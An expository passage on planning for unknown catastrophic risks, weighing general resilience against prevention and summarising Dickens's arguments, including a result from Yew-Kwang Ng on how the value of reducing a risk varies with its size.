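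The case for resilience is strongest if the lists mainly leave out combined failures. Stores of food, spare parts for power grids and governments that can cooperate in a crisis would all help, whatever the cause. They would help much less against a danger that leaves no survivors or permanently takes control away from people. Such dangers are also the most likely to occur without smaller precedents, so societies could not count on learning from a milder disaster first. They would have to be prevented before they first occur, which usually means that someone must have identified them.

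Some precautions against unknown risks could make a known one worse. Dickens reports that Pamlin and Armstrong suggested better risk assessment, global coordination, further research, and smart sensors and surveillance to detect trouble early. But Bostrom had named advanced surveillance as something that might make a world dictatorship permanent.

Dickens thought a large unknown risk would be a reason to put relatively more effort into general robustness. But he doubted that this should change much in practice, because known risks are easier to work on and the world already neglects them. He also cited a result from the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, in which a higher chance of catastrophe can make it less worthwhile to reduce that chance. Suppose the risk is constant, and a project permanently cuts it by a tenth. At 1 per cent per century, humanity can expect to last 100 centuries, and the project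 adds 11. At 10 per cent, it can expect only 10, and the project adds about one. But Dickens thought people could probably reduce a large risk faster than a small one, and he doubted that a single investment would lower the risk for good.
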